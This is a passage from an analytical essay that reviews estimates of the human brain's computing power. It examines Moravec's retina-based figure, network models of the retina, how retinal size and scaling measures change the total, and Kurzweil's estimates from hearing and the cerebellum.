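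Some useful models are smaller still. In *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells*, Sridhar, Vystrčilová and colleagues (2026) recorded from marmosets and reduced each cell's input to two numbers, the average brightness of its patch and the amount of contrast within it. After measuring a cell's spatial and temporal filters, they had only four parameters left to fit. On natural films, the correlation between prediction and response was 5 or 6 per cent higher for parasol cells than with a standard model that uses average brightness alone. It was 32 per cent higher for a group of large cells and no higher for OFF midget cells, which are small. On flickering random patterns, the model also predicted most cells' responses better than a more elaborate model did, though Sridhar and colleagues expect the elaborate model to improve with more data. They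 did not compare their model with a deep network, so it is hard to say how much less accurate the small model is.

Moravec's list does omit some of the retina's functions, but if Meister's account of the circuit is right, those omissions explain less of the gap than the requirement for precise spikes and the lack of any effort to reduce computation.

### How much detail does a full model need?

The figures of 10¹³ or 10¹⁴ could be too low, because neither network has been shown to reproduce everything a whole human retina does. Their inputs are small and in black and white. The experiments covered a narrow range of scenes, and Baccus's laboratory had hardly tested dim light or sudden changes between bright and dim. It also had not checked whether the network reproduces correlations between cells, which most researchers think carry information.

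Resolution may require the most computation. Baccus estimates that the human retina has about five million cones, the receptors used in bright light, and a million ganglion cells. The smallest version of the salamander network has one pixel per ganglion cell. An input at the resolution of the cones would have five times as many, and the first layer, which does most of the computation, would need at least five times as much. Finer input seems to help. When D'Agostino and colleagues gave a network 16 times as many pixels on one set of mouse recordings, it captured more of the explainable variance.

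In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019), Meister says that a model with three variables gets the retina's adaptation to light about 80 per cent right. He expects modelling adaptation to take much less computing than modelling the retina's immediate response to an image.

Open Philanthropy also asked Meister, Baccus and E.J. Chichilnisky, a Stanford neuroscientist who is developing an artificial retina, how much biological detail a model would need. None of them thought it necessary to simulate each cell's chemistry and electrical channels. Meister would use at most one "point neuron" per cell, a unit that adds up its inputs and produces a single output, and thought fewer would probably be enough. He keeps this view in his 2025 article but allows exceptions. For example, each branch of one type of amacrine cell seems to compute motion separately, so a modeller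 can treat each branch as its own unit.

Baccus suggested about one simple unit per retinal cell, or one for every two or three of the cells between input and output. He thought a fairly small network would likely be enough. Signals inside the branches of some cells might require five layers instead of three, but his laboratory had not seen improvement from adding layers.

Chichilnisky was more cautious in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky* (2020). He said that each cell probably does something more complicated than the simplest models allow, and that the field is "not that close" to reproducing the retina's code. His laboratory had recorded about 50 billion spikes from some 500,000 ganglion cells, but he was not sure this was enough, because the range of possible images is so large. Humans have about 20 types of ganglion cell, some perhaps simpler than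 others, and retinas differ between species and individuals, so computing estimates based on salamander retinas should be treated with caution.

The three specialists agree that detailed biology is unnecessary, and this is some evidence because they have tried to predict how real cells behave. But it is still the opinion of three people. Chichilnisky himself said that researchers' views on the right level of detail partly reflect what they are good at, and that nobody has proved the point either way.

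### Reproducing spikes and reproducing sight

According to Baccus, a model would be good enough if it predicted each cell's response as well as the cell's own earlier responses do and also captured the correlations between cells. Such a model would, almost by definition, contain everything the retina communicates to the brain.

A person might see perfectly well with much less computing. Meister's 2025 article estimates that human perception extracts only about ten bits per second from an image, while the cones can carry about a billion. Most of the detail is lost somewhere between the cones and perception, and the networks may well use much of their computing to predict some of that lost detail. But nobody knows which errors are harmless. Chichilnisky points out that a person might not notice a given inaccuracy in a model's spikes, while Baccus points out that a model might miss a tiger hiding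 in the bushes and lose almost nothing in its correlation score.

An implant would be the obvious test, because its wearer could report what they saw. In 2019 Meister said that people with artificial retinas were still functionally blind, but he attributed this to the connection rather than the computing. The electrodes stimulated many nerve fibres at once, and the surgeon could not know in advance which ones. He said researchers generally agreed that, with a one-to-one connection to the optic nerve, they could compute spikes that would let the brain see. Computing is still a practical constraint, as Chichilnisky noted, because large networks need hardware that draws a lot of power and an implant has little to spare.

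### The sum with a model built for small hardware

Engineers who model the retina for prostheses therefore have a reason to limit computation that Maheswaranathan and Batty did not. In *Neuromorphic Retina*, Phillip, Nath and colleagues (2025) put a model of the retina on a small reprogrammable chip. The model subtracts the signal around each pixel from the signal at its centre, adjusts to brightness and contrast, and turns the result into spikes. It processes images of 128 by 128 pixels at 200 frames per second.

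Most of its arithmetic is in three spatial filters, of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 5 × 5 pixels. Allowing one pixel per ganglion cell, the sum is:

- One pixel, one frame: 9 + 25 + 25 = 59 multiplications and as many additions, or 118 operations.
- One pixel, one second: 118 × 200 = about 24,000 operations.
- The retina: 24,000 × 1,000,000 = 2.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per second.

The temporal filters, contrast adjustment and spike generation would add perhaps a few dozen operations per pixel per frame, which barely changes the total. The total is 24 times Moravec's figure and about 1/400 of the 10¹³ from the salamander network. It assumes 118 operations per pixel per frame, close to the 100 that Moravec allowed for a detection, so nearly all the difference from Moravec's total comes from running at 200 frames per second instead of ten.

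Carlsmith cites another estimate of about this size. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar (2010) counted one multiplication per synapse, twelve times a second, and estimated that the retina's work takes at least 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

Phillip and colleagues' model takes little computing, but it also reproduces less of what the retina does than the networks do. Its filters are predefined, whereas the networks learned theirs from recorded spikes, and it leaves out the direction-selective cells and most of the other specialised types that Meister describes. It is closer to Moravec's programs, which also model what the retina is for, than to the networks.

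In *Programmable Silicon Retina on Pixel Processor Array*, Lewandowski, Marcireau and colleagues (2026) programmed a closely related model onto a 256-by-256-pixel camera chip that computes at each pixel and draws just under one watt. They then trained small networks on the model's output and on that of a standard event camera, which signals only changes in brightness. The networks trained on the retina model's output were worse at reconstructing the original picture, but they predicted where people would look in a video with 13 per cent lower error, using 47 per cent fewer signals. So a model that needs little computing can discard much of an image and still keep what one visual task requires.

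Although predicting where people look falls far short of seeing, 10¹⁰ operations per second seems a better starting point than 10¹³ for estimating the computing behind sight. The higher figure includes the computing needed to match spike patterns whose importance nobody has established. Finding out how much of that precision a person needs would require an implant that can stimulate optic nerve fibres individually.

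## Should a region be scaled up by volume, mass, neurons, synapses or energy?

Moravec multiplied his figure for the retina's computing by 100,000 because he took the brain to be 100,000 times the retina's size. Comparing neurons would have given a factor of about 1,000, and comparing synapses might have given a million. In a report for Coefficient Giving, Carlsmith calculates the ratio of brain to retina on each measure. He then multiplies Moravec's retina figure, and the two figures from networks trained on recorded cells, by each ratio to get totals in operations per second.

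| Measure | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec's 10⁹ | From the salamander network's 10¹³ | From the recurrent network's 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10³ to 10⁵ | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
| Neurons | 10³ to 10⁴ | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ |
| Energy use | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

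The lowest and highest totals, 10¹² and 10²⁰, differ by a factor of 100 million. The choice of retina figure contributes a factor of 100,000, and the choice of scaling factor contributes a factor of 1,000. If we start from 10¹⁰, roughly what a retina model built for small hardware needs, the same scaling factors give totals between 10¹³ and 10¹⁶.

The range for neurons depends mostly on whether one counts the light-sensitive cells. Carlsmith compares a brain of about 100 billion neurons with a retina of about 100 million with these cells, or tens of millions without them. Better counts lower the ratio that includes them. Kolb's *Facts and Figures concerning the human retina* gives 110 to 125 million rods, the receptors for dim light, and 6.4 million cones, from a count made in 1935. The other cells probably bring the retina's total to about 150 million neurons, so the brain's 86 billion are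 only about 570 times as many. Baccus suggested to Carlsmith that counting the cones and ignoring the rods may make more sense for sight in bright light, which would put the ratio back in the thousands.

### How big is a retina?

The brain's volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres is 100,000 times the retina's only if the retina measures 0.015 cubic centimetres. Moravec's dimensions, taken at face value, make the retina larger, and they vary between texts. His online book chapter, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), describes the retina as "less than a centimeter square" and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre at that thickness is 0.05 cubic centimetres, which makes the brain 30,000 times as large. His 2000 article leaves out the light-sensitive cells and describes the circuitry that detects edges and motion as a patch a tenth of a millimetre thick and two centimetres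 wide. If the patch is round, the ratio is about 48,000. The later figure of 0.02 grams gives a ratio of 75,000.

Real retinas are a good deal larger, because they line most of the inside of the eyeball. Kolb gives a width of 32 millimetres, measured along the curve, and a calculated area of 1,094 square millimetres. *Determination of retinal surface area*, by Nagra, Gilmartin and colleagues, reports a mean area of 1,363 square millimetres from magnetic resonance scans of 73 adults. The volunteers were somewhat short-sighted on average, and short-sighted eyes have larger retinas, but the method also left out about 94 square millimetres at the very back of the eye, where movement spoiled the images. The paper lists earlier results that include 1,204 square millimetres from dissections of donated eyes and 1,134 from a geometrical model. An area of 1,200 square millimetres is a reasonable middle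 value.

Thickness varies more across the retina. Kiciński and Gawęcki (2024), in *Choroidal and Retinal Thicknesses in Healthy Eyes*, measured 125 eyes with a scanner that uses reflected light. The retina averaged 335 micrometres in the central three millimetres, and between 206 and 243 micrometres in the sectors of a ring from nine to 18 millimetres across. Weighted by area, their results come to about 240 micrometres for the whole 18-millimetre circle. But that circle covers only about a fifth of the retina, which by Kolb's figures thins to 80 micrometres at the rim. eOphtha's *anatomy of retina*, a reference page, gives an overall average of 200 micrometres, which may be slightly high.

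With these measurements, Moravec's sum becomes:

- The retina: 1,200 square millimetres × 0.2 millimetres = 240 cubic millimetres, or 0.24 cubic centimetres.
- The scaling factor: 1,500 ÷ 0.24 = 6,250.
- The brain: 10⁹ × 6,250 = about 6 × 10¹² instructions per second.

This is a sixteenth of Moravec's total. Other reasonable choices of area and thickness give a scaling factor between about 5,000 and 8,000, far below Moravec's 100,000.

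The low end of Carlsmith's range for the retina's mass comes from Sarpeshkar, who calculated 0.4 grams from an area of 2,500 square millimetres and a thickness of 160 micrometres. The thickness is plausible, but the area can't be right for one eye. Nagra and colleagues found that the entire inner surface of the eyeball, including the part with no retina, averages 2,058 square millimetres. Sarpeshkar's figure may have come from counting two retinas, which have an area of about 1,200 square millimetres each. At his thickness, one retina of that area would weigh about 0.19 grams.

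| Basis | Retina, cm³ or grams | Brain ÷ retina | Whole brain, from 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's later weight, circuitry only | 0.02 | 75,000 | 7.5 × 10¹³ |
| Moravec's dimensions of 2000, circuitry only | 0.03 | 48,000 | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Moravec's dimensions of 1998 | 0.05 | 30,000 | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Measured area, circuitry only | 0.12 | 12,500 | 1.2 × 10¹³ |
| Measured area and full thickness | 0.24 | 6,250 | 6 × 10¹² |
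| Sarpeshkar's weight | 0.4 | 3,750 | 4 × 10¹² |

Moravec could fairly object that the light-sensitive cells are detectors, not circuitry. The fourth row allows for this by keeping his tenth of a millimetre for the circuitry and correcting only the area, and the total is still an eighth of the one he published. But if the retina's detectors are excluded, the parts of the brain that don't compute should be excluded too. Foresight Institute's *Early retirement*, a commentary on Moravec's estimate, points out that the brain consists largely of bundles of wiring and the retina does not. Leaving the wiring out of the brain's 1,500 grams would lower the ratio further.

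### Sandberg and Moravec on volume and neurons

In the 1998 commentary on Moravec's paper, Anders Sandberg argued that the retina may be unrepresentative of the brain because it is highly optimised and repeats much the same circuit everywhere. He also objected that the retina has to be flat to do its job, which lengthens the distances between cells. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, appears to be a dense three-dimensional network, which Sandberg thought could have significantly more computing power.

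Sandberg also rejected scaling by volume, because the tissues differ too much in structure and constraints. He proposed scaling by neuron count instead. He gave the brain 10¹¹ to 10¹² neurons and the retina 10⁸, a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000. From this he concluded that Moravec's 100 million MIPS might be one or two orders of magnitude "too small".

His own numbers imply the opposite. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 1,000 to 10,000 gives one to ten million MIPS for the brain, so Moravec's figure would be ten to 100 times too large. With 86 billion neurons, it would be a little over 100 times too large. Moravec's reply did not mention the error.

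Sandberg may have had his next calculation in mind, which does give a higher total:

- Columns: the cortex has 30 billion neurons in groups of about 100, each group representing a single state, which he rounded to 10⁸ groups.
- Links: each group connects to about one per cent of the others, which gives 10¹⁴ links.
- Signals: at 100 spikes per second, 10¹⁶ signals cross the links every second.

At one instruction per signal, this comes to 10¹⁰ MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's estimate. (Dividing 30 billion by 100 actually gives 3 × 10⁸ groups, and without the rounding the answer would be nine times higher.) But this calculation counts connections and signals in the cortex and doesn't use the retina or any machine, so it can't show that Moravec scaled the retina up by too little.

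Moravec replied that volume, or mass, since "it's all water", is a far better guide than neuron count. Natural selection can produce two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, and both options require the same materials and energy. He therefore expected brain structures to get as much useful computing as possible out of each unit of volume, however many cells that took. He suggested that one neuron with 10,000 synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. The single neuron in that example has four times as many synapses as the other 50 combined, so Moravec was not treating computing as proportional to synapses either.

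Moravec has a good point against neuron count. Neurons vary enormously in size, and there is no obvious reason why a tiny one should do as much as a huge one. His case for volume is weaker. If tissue takes a lot of resources to maintain, natural selection should favour extra tissue wherever it most improves survival, which need not be where it does the most computing. A cubic millimetre of fibres that carries signals quickly across the brain can justify the resources it uses without computing anything. Even if every region computed as much as its tissue allowed, that limit might be higher per unit of volume in some regions than in others. Moravec partly conceded this when he said that the retina might do more or less computing for its volume than the average region.

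The choice between scaling by volume and scaling by neuron count matters less than it seemed to in 1998, because the retina is larger than Moravec assumed. With his dimensions, the two methods gave answers that differed a hundredfold. With the measured retinal volume of 0.24 cubic centimetres, they differ about tenfold. Moravec said in 2004 that he had switched to volume because brain neurons are larger than retinal ones. They do tend to be larger, but by less than he assumed.

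In Edge's *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec wrote that most of the brain remains mysterious but that all its neurons seem to work about as hard as those in the visual system. Taken literally, that is an argument for scaling by neuron count rather than by volume, as he did elsewhere.

### The cerebellum

Within the brain, a region's share of the neurons can also differ from its share of the mass. The difference is largest in the cerebellum, which has about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons and about 10 per cent of its mass. Carlsmith puts the cerebellum's share of the brain's energy use below 10 per cent. Most cerebellar neurons are granule cells, around 50 billion by one count, and these seem to have comparatively few synapses each.

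Suppose a machine could do everything the cerebellum does with 10¹² FLOP/s. Scaling up by neurons would give 1.25 × 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain, while scaling up by mass would give 10¹³ FLOP/s. The choice between these measures therefore makes an eightfold difference to any estimate that starts from the cerebellum, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's did.

If the machine instead did everything *except* the cerebellum's work, again with 10¹² FLOP/s, scaling by neurons would give 5 × 10¹² for the whole brain and scaling by mass only 1.1 × 10¹². So neuron count gives the lower estimate when the starting region has small, crowded neurons, like the cerebellum or the retina, and the higher one when its neurons are large. With a machine for each part, we could test whether computing per neuron or computing per gram stayed closer to constant between the regions, but no such pair of machines exists.

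The choice also affects how much of the brain's total comes from the cerebellum. If we scale up from the retina by neuron count, the cerebellum accounts for 80 per cent of the estimate. Someone interested mainly in language or reasoning might want to leave most of that out, which would cut the total to as little as a fifth. If we scale by mass, leaving out the cerebellum lowers the total by only a tenth. Carlsmith includes the cerebellum because he wants enough computing power for everything a brain can do, and skills such as surgery and calligraphy probably depend on it. People who lack a cerebellum generally have various impairments.

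Brain surgery also gives some reason to doubt that capacity is proportional to mass. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere of the brain to stop severe seizures. Carlsmith cites a study by Pulsifer and colleagues (2004) in which IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of 53 such patients. But the affected hemisphere may have contributed little before the operation, and an IQ test covers only some of what a brain does. Carlsmith doubts that allowing for dispensable tissue would change an estimate by as much as a factor of ten.

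### Synapses and energy

Scaling by synapses gives by far the largest factor, because neurons in the brain seem to have many more synapses than neurons in the retina. If the retina has a billion synapses, it has around ten per neuron. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, or 1,200 to 12,000 per neuron.

There is a good argument for scaling by the number of synapses. Signals combine at synapses, and in a network model each connection takes a multiplication and an addition, whatever the size of the cells. Meister told Open Philanthropy that multiplying the number of synapses by the rate at which spikes arrive seemed roughly the right way to set a computing budget for the brain, though he had not done the calculation himself.

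The figure of one billion synapses in the retina comes from Sarpeshkar, and Carlsmith could not tell where Sarpeshkar got it. If the retina has ten billion, the scaling factor falls from between 100,000 and a million to between 10,000 and 100,000. A modern count would probably improve the estimate of the brain's computing power more than any further argument about volume.

Counting synapses also ignores how active they are. Drexler's 2019 report assumes that typical brain tissue has less neural activity per unit of volume than a retina responding to light. If so, the brain exceeds the retina by less in signals than in synapses, and the ratio of synapses overstates how much more work the brain does. Meister's version avoids this problem because it multiplies the synapse count by the rate of arriving spikes.

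The highest totals in Carlsmith's table look doubtful for another reason. If the retina needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and has a billion synapses, each synapse accounts for 100,000 FLOP per second. At Merkle's rate of ten impulses per second, that is 10,000 FLOP per impulse, whereas Carlsmith's own synapse-based estimate uses at most 100. The network needs so much arithmetic partly because nobody tried to reduce it. The total reaches 10²⁰ through multiplying by the ratio of synapses, which assumes that the same waste is necessary at every synapse in the brain.

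Energy is attractive as a measure because sending signals takes energy, so a busy region should use more than a quiet one of the same size. It also fits Moravec's argument about the biological resources a region uses at least as well as volume does. But the factor of 4,000 depends on the retina's mass, because Sarpeshkar estimated the energy use of the rods from their weight, taking them to be half of a 0.4-gram retina. If the retina weighs half as much as he thought, his method gives it half the energy use, and the factor rises to about 8,000. Sarpeshkar's figures also understate the retina's energy use per gram. They put it at about the same rate as the brain's, whereas retinal tissue consumes oxygen faster than any other tissue in the body. A higher rate would lower the factor again, so 4,000 may not be far off.

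Much of that energy, however, has little to do with computing. Sarpeshkar's 2.1 milliwatts is for rods in the dark, when there is no light to detect. Scaling by energy treats the energy used to detect light as if it were used to process an image.

With the corrected size of the retina, volume and energy give factors of several thousand, and neurons give between about 600 and several thousand. Only synapses give a factor of 100,000 or more. I would not simply choose the factor most measures agree on, because volume and energy rely on the same estimate of the retina's weight, and synapses are the most directly connected with arithmetic.

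### Differences that no ratio captures

Even with a perfect count of cells or synapses, we would not know whether a cell or synapse in the cortex does as much computing as one in the retina. The two tissues differ in several ways that could affect this.

**Learning.** Meister says researchers have looked for learning in the retina more elaborate than its adaptation to light, such as the storage of images, and found none. Chichilnisky thinks experience probably changes the brain much more than the retina, but sees this as a difference of degree. Carlsmith regards this difference as an especially important reason why estimates from the retina could be too low. In artificial networks, a training step takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as running the network on the same example. If the brain's learning were comparable, it would multiply the total by a small factor, but nobody knows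 whether it is.

Signals in the retina flow almost entirely in one direction, towards the optic nerve. Cortical neurons have more connections, many of which form feedback loops. Baccus thought this might be the trickiest difference between the retina and the cortex. A feedback connection takes no more arithmetic than a forward one each time a program uses it. The extra computing would come from running the loop repeatedly or in very short time steps.

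Sandberg noted that the retina's structure is repetitive, but he did not spell out how this affects scaling up from it. The salamander network can share most of its arithmetic among many ganglion cells only because neighbouring cells do nearly the same thing. A less repetitive region might allow less sharing, and would then need more computing per neuron than the retina does.

Kolb lists more than 50 types of neuron in a typical mammalian retina, and Meister puts the number of cell types at perhaps a hundred. Chichilnisky points out that the differences between types matter a great deal in the retina, and that biologists have catalogued the types there much more fully than in the brain as a whole. Having many cell types makes the brain harder to model, but it doesn't obviously increase the arithmetic, since a program can simulate a hundred kinds of unit with no more arithmetic than the same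 number of units of one kind, if each kind is equally simple.

Pyramidal cells, the main large neurons of the cortex, have a tuft of distant dendrites that behaves differently from the rest of the cell. Meister says that modeling each cell as two simple units, one for the tuft and one for the body, captures this fairly well, which would roughly double the computing for those cells.

The Foresight Institute commentary uses some of these differences to cut Moravec's total by up to a factor of ten, to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ operations per second. It notes that the retina is probably highly optimised, does not learn and is not mostly wiring. The first and third points support a cut, but the second supports an increase, because the brain has to do the work of learning and the retina does not.

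According to Carlsmith, several retina specialists were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina. Meister told Open Philanthropy that there is "nothing particularly simplistic" about the retina compared with other neural circuits, and that he would accept the scaled-up estimate as an upper limit on the difficulty of simulating the brain. He expects human-level AI to need less computing power because a computer doesn't need the brain's redundancy. The brain has to work with noisy synapses and uses huge numbers of neurons to represent a single variable, probably because one neuron can't do so reliably.

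The result is an upper limit only if the rest of the brain is no harder to imitate, per gram or per synapse, than the retina. Meister accepts that neurons elsewhere could in theory rely on complex chemical computations that models of the retina leave out. He prefers to start from the simplest explanation and add to it only when the evidence requires. That is a sensible way to build models, but it can still lead to an underestimate in regions where, as he also says, researchers don't yet know which features of the signals matter.

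## What do hearing, the cerebellum, speech recognition and translation give?

Estimators have also tried starting points other than the retina. In a 2005 book, Ray Kurzweil set Moravec's figure beside two others, one from a model of hearing and one from a simulation of the cerebellum. Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute starts from whole tasks that software could already perform, including transcribing speech and translating. Carlsmith includes all four calculations in his report for Coefficient Giving but did not vet them.

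| Estimate | What the machine does | Machine, operations per second | Share of the brain | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Locates sounds | 10¹¹ | 0.1% | 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Simulates 10⁴ cerebellar neurons | 10⁸ | 10⁴ of 10¹¹ neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Drexler, 2019 | Transcribes speech | 10⁹ | 0.1% | 10¹² |
| Drexler, 2019 | Translates one sentence per second | 10¹¹ | 1% | 10¹³ |

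The totals differ by up to a factor of a thousand. None of the calculations includes a performance multiplier, so each treats the machine as doing the task as well as the brain does.

### Lloyd Watts's model of hearing

Sound enters the nervous system through the cochlea, a coiled tube in the inner ear that separates frequencies. Clusters of neurons in the brainstem then compare the signals from the two ears, and later stages, up to the auditory cortex, work out what is making each sound. Lloyd Watts, an engineer who founded the company Audience, began building software models of this pathway in 1998. Watts (2007), in *Commercializing Auditory Neuroscience*, describes the commercial system that grew out of them. It picks one voice out of a noisy recording in five stages:

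- A model of the cochlea splits the sound into frequencies. It updates its output with every audio sample, whereas a standard frequency analysis often updates only every 10 milliseconds.
- The program measures the pitch and onset of each component, and how its timing and loudness differ between two microphones.
- It groups components with similar measurements into streams, such as a voice or a siren.
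- It selects the stream that the user wants.
- It turns that stream back into sound.

In one demonstration, a handset isolated a caller's voice on a street corner from a nearby conversation, a passing car and a ringing phone.

Watts's team checked its models of individual stages with the neuroscientists who had done the original research. That is a fair test of whether each stage resembles its biological counterpart, but not of whether the system locates or separates sounds as well as a person. Watts didn't expect a realistic model of the whole pathway until sometime between 2015 and 2020. Two years before Watts wrote this, Kurzweil had credited Watts's group with "functionally equivalent re-creations" of the brain regions involved. Carlsmith quotes the passage in his notes for Open Philanthropy.

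Kurzweil's figure of 10¹¹ calculations per second is Watts's estimate of what human-level sound localisation would take. It is much more than the early models used. In *Reverse-Engineering the Human Auditory Pathway*, Watts (2012) recalls that by 2003 a 1.4 GHz single-core computer could run models of the cochlea and brainstem in real time, one process at a time. Such a computer could do perhaps five billion arithmetic operations per second at most. Watts may have been allowing for running all the processes together and at higher quality, but Kurzweil does not show how the figure was calculated.

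The 0.1 per cent is harder to defend. Kurzweil says that the "auditory cortex regions" responsible make up at least that share of the brain's neurons, but gives no source. The cortex also seems to be the wrong region. The brainstem first compares when a sound reaches each ear, and Watts had modelled the brainstem by 2003. A share of 0.1 per cent would be 86 million neurons, but counts in monkeys suggest that all the hearing centres below the cortex have only around a million. If the human number is similar, their share is about 0.0012 per cent, and the estimate rises by a factor of more than 80.

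| Machine, operations per second | Region doing the matched task | Share of neurons | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹, Watts's estimate | Auditory cortex | 0.1% | 10¹⁴ |
| 5 × 10⁹, the most a 2003 computer could do | Auditory cortex | 0.1% | 5 × 10¹² |
| 10¹¹, Watts's estimate | Centres below the cortex | 0.0012% | 9 × 10¹⁵ |
| 5 × 10⁹, the most a 2003 computer could do | Centres below the cortex | 0.0012% | 4 × 10¹⁴ |

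The last row comes closest to pairing an actual program with the brain region it modelled. Its total is near Kurzweil's only because two large changes happen to roughly cancel out. The total also leaves out the computing power needed to run all the processes at once and to make them as good as human hearing.

Some of the machine's arithmetic also does work that neurons don't do. The cochlea separates frequencies largely through the vibration of its membrane, while a program has to calculate the result. Watts also points out that a telephone must turn its signals back into sound, which the brain never does. An estimator should subtract the arithmetic for both tasks before scaling up to the whole brain.

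The cochlea probably does only a small part of the computation in hearing. Western Sydney University's *Modelling the Human Auditory System* shows CAR-FAC, a software model of the cochlea developed by the hearing researcher Dick Lyon, running in real time. A model of this type with 100 frequency channels, 22,000 audio samples per second and an assumed 50 operations per channel for each sample would need roughly 10⁸ operations per second for one ear. Two ears would need about 0.2 per cent of Watts's 10¹¹, so most of that total must be for later stages, which neuroscientists understand less well.

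Researchers have since made progress on the cortex. By 2011, according to Watts, a 2 GHz computer with eight virtual cores could run models of several cortical processes at once, including separating mixed sounds and understanding speech. Such a machine could supply at most about 10¹¹ operations per second, so Kurzweil's pairing of that number with the cortex now looks less odd. But Watts claimed only progress towards reverse-engineering the pathway, with much still to discover.

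A 2018 study by Kell and colleagues, which Carlsmith suggests as a possible basis for another estimate, tests performance better. They trained a neural network to recognise speech and music. It did both tasks as well as people and made similar errors, though nobody had trained it to copy them. It also predicted brain-scan responses throughout the auditory cortex substantially better than older models based on sound filters. An estimator could count this network's operations and would have good grounds for setting g near 1 on those two tasks. The estimator would still have to guess what share of the auditory cortex the tasks use, since people also use this region to follow melodies, judge a speaker's mood and notice that a noise has stopped.

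### The cerebellum simulation

Kurzweil's other estimate comes from a simulation that Javier Medina, Michael Mauk and colleagues built at the University of Texas. It had more than 10,000 neurons and 300,000 synapses, and included all the main cell types in the cerebellum. A computer connected the cells at random within rules taken from anatomy.

The team tested the simulation on eyelid conditioning, a simple kind of learning that depends on the cerebellum. An experimenter plays a tone and then blows a puff of air at the subject's eye. After 100 to 200 repetitions, the subject closes the eye on hearing the tone. If the tone is then played many times without the puff, the response fades. The simulation received signals for the tone and the puff through the same two kinds of input fibre that carry them in an animal, and it learned and then unlearned the response. When the researchers deleted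 parts of the network, it failed in much the same way as rabbits with damage to the corresponding parts of the cerebellum. The simulation reproduced many of the known features of eyelid conditioning, though not all, and only after the team had adjusted a number of parameters.

Kurzweil put the simulation's cost at 10⁸ calculations per second, or 10⁴ per neuron, and multiplied by 10¹¹ neurons to get 10¹⁵. Because the cerebellum's neurons are so small and crowded, the same simulation gives quite different totals on other measures:

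- By neurons: 10⁴ per neuron × 10¹¹ neurons = 10¹⁵ calculations per second.
- By mass: 10⁴ × 69 billion cerebellar neurons = 7 × 10¹⁴ for the cerebellum. Dividing by its 10 per cent share of the brain's mass gives 7 × 10¹⁵ for the brain.
- By synapses: 10⁸ ÷ 300,000 = about 330 per synapse. Multiplying by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses gives 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷.

A more basic problem is that Kurzweil's figure is the computation needed to simulate 10,000 cells with a particular set of equations, so it isn't really a functional estimate. Getting an eyelid to close on time could take far less. A program could divide the second after the tone into 100 steps, keep one adjustable weight for each step, and strengthen the weights that were active just before the puff. Even if it updated every weight 100 times a second, at four operations each, it would use 40,000 operations per second, or 1/2,500 of what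 the simulation uses. It would probably miss many of the finer features of the animals' behaviour, but it would learn to blink at about the right moment.

We can't scale up from that program either, because nobody knows what fraction of the cerebellum a blink uses. An estimate based on cell counts doesn't need that fraction, but it again depends on how much of the detail inside a cell matters.

Larger simulations show more clearly the difference between simulating cells and reproducing their function. The Texas laboratory later expanded its network from 12,000 granule cells, the small neurons that make up most of the cerebellum, to more than a million. By Kurzweil's method, the region's computing power had grown almost a hundredfold. Yet the larger network learned eyelid conditioning only slightly better, and only on one measure. It also learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, a standard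 exercise in machine learning. Eyelid conditioning may be too easy to show what the additional cells are for, but if so, it is also too easy to show how much computing the cells do.

Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki (2020) ran the largest simulation, a human-sized cerebellum with 68 billion neurons, on a Japanese supercomputer (*Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer*). The model produced plausible patterns of neural activity when they tested it on a reflex in which the eyes follow a moving scene. It ran 578 times slower than real time, using all 82,944 of the computer's processors.

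The K computer's rated speed was about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, so running the simulation in real time would have taken a machine rated at about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. That is roughly 9 × 10⁷ FLOP/s per neuron, or 9,000 times Kurzweil's figure. Scaling by mass would put the whole brain at 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The simulation surely did much less arithmetic than the rated speed would allow, because processors running a spiking network spend time waiting for data. But the comparison shows how much the computing required depends on the program and the hardware. The two teams simulated the same kind of tissue, and neither was trying to find the least computing that could do the tissue's job.

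Dettmers (2015), a deep-learning researcher's comparison of brains and neural networks, makes a similar complaint about brain simulations in general. Dettmers argues that they can confirm that a set of rules produces realistic activity, but don't reveal what the signals mean or what function they serve. Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the Texas simulation, because its builders compared it with an animal's behaviour as well as its neural activity. But how the cerebellum times a blink so precisely was still an open question two decades later, when *A Biologically Plausible Spiking Neural Model of Eyeblink Conditioning in the Cerebellum* offered one possible mechanism, a loop between granule cells and the cells that inhibit them.

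### Kurzweil's case from agreement

Kurzweil's estimates from the retina, hearing and the cerebellum all led to totals between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵, but he could have reached quite different totals with equally reasonable choices. He thought that the estimates supported one another, and used 10¹⁶ in later calculations to be conservative. With the retina's measured size, however, Moravec's method gives about 6 × 10¹². The hearing estimate could be anywhere from 5 × 10¹² to 9 × 10¹⁵, depending on which program the estimator pairs with which region, and the cerebellum estimate measures something else.

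In a 2012 book he tried another route. He supposed that the neocortex, the larger and newer part of the brain's outer layer, contains 300 million "pattern recognizers", small groups of neurons that each learn one pattern. He allowed 3,000 calculations to imitate one cycle of a recogniser, and 100 cycles per second:

- One recogniser: 3,000 × 100 = 300,000 calculations per second.
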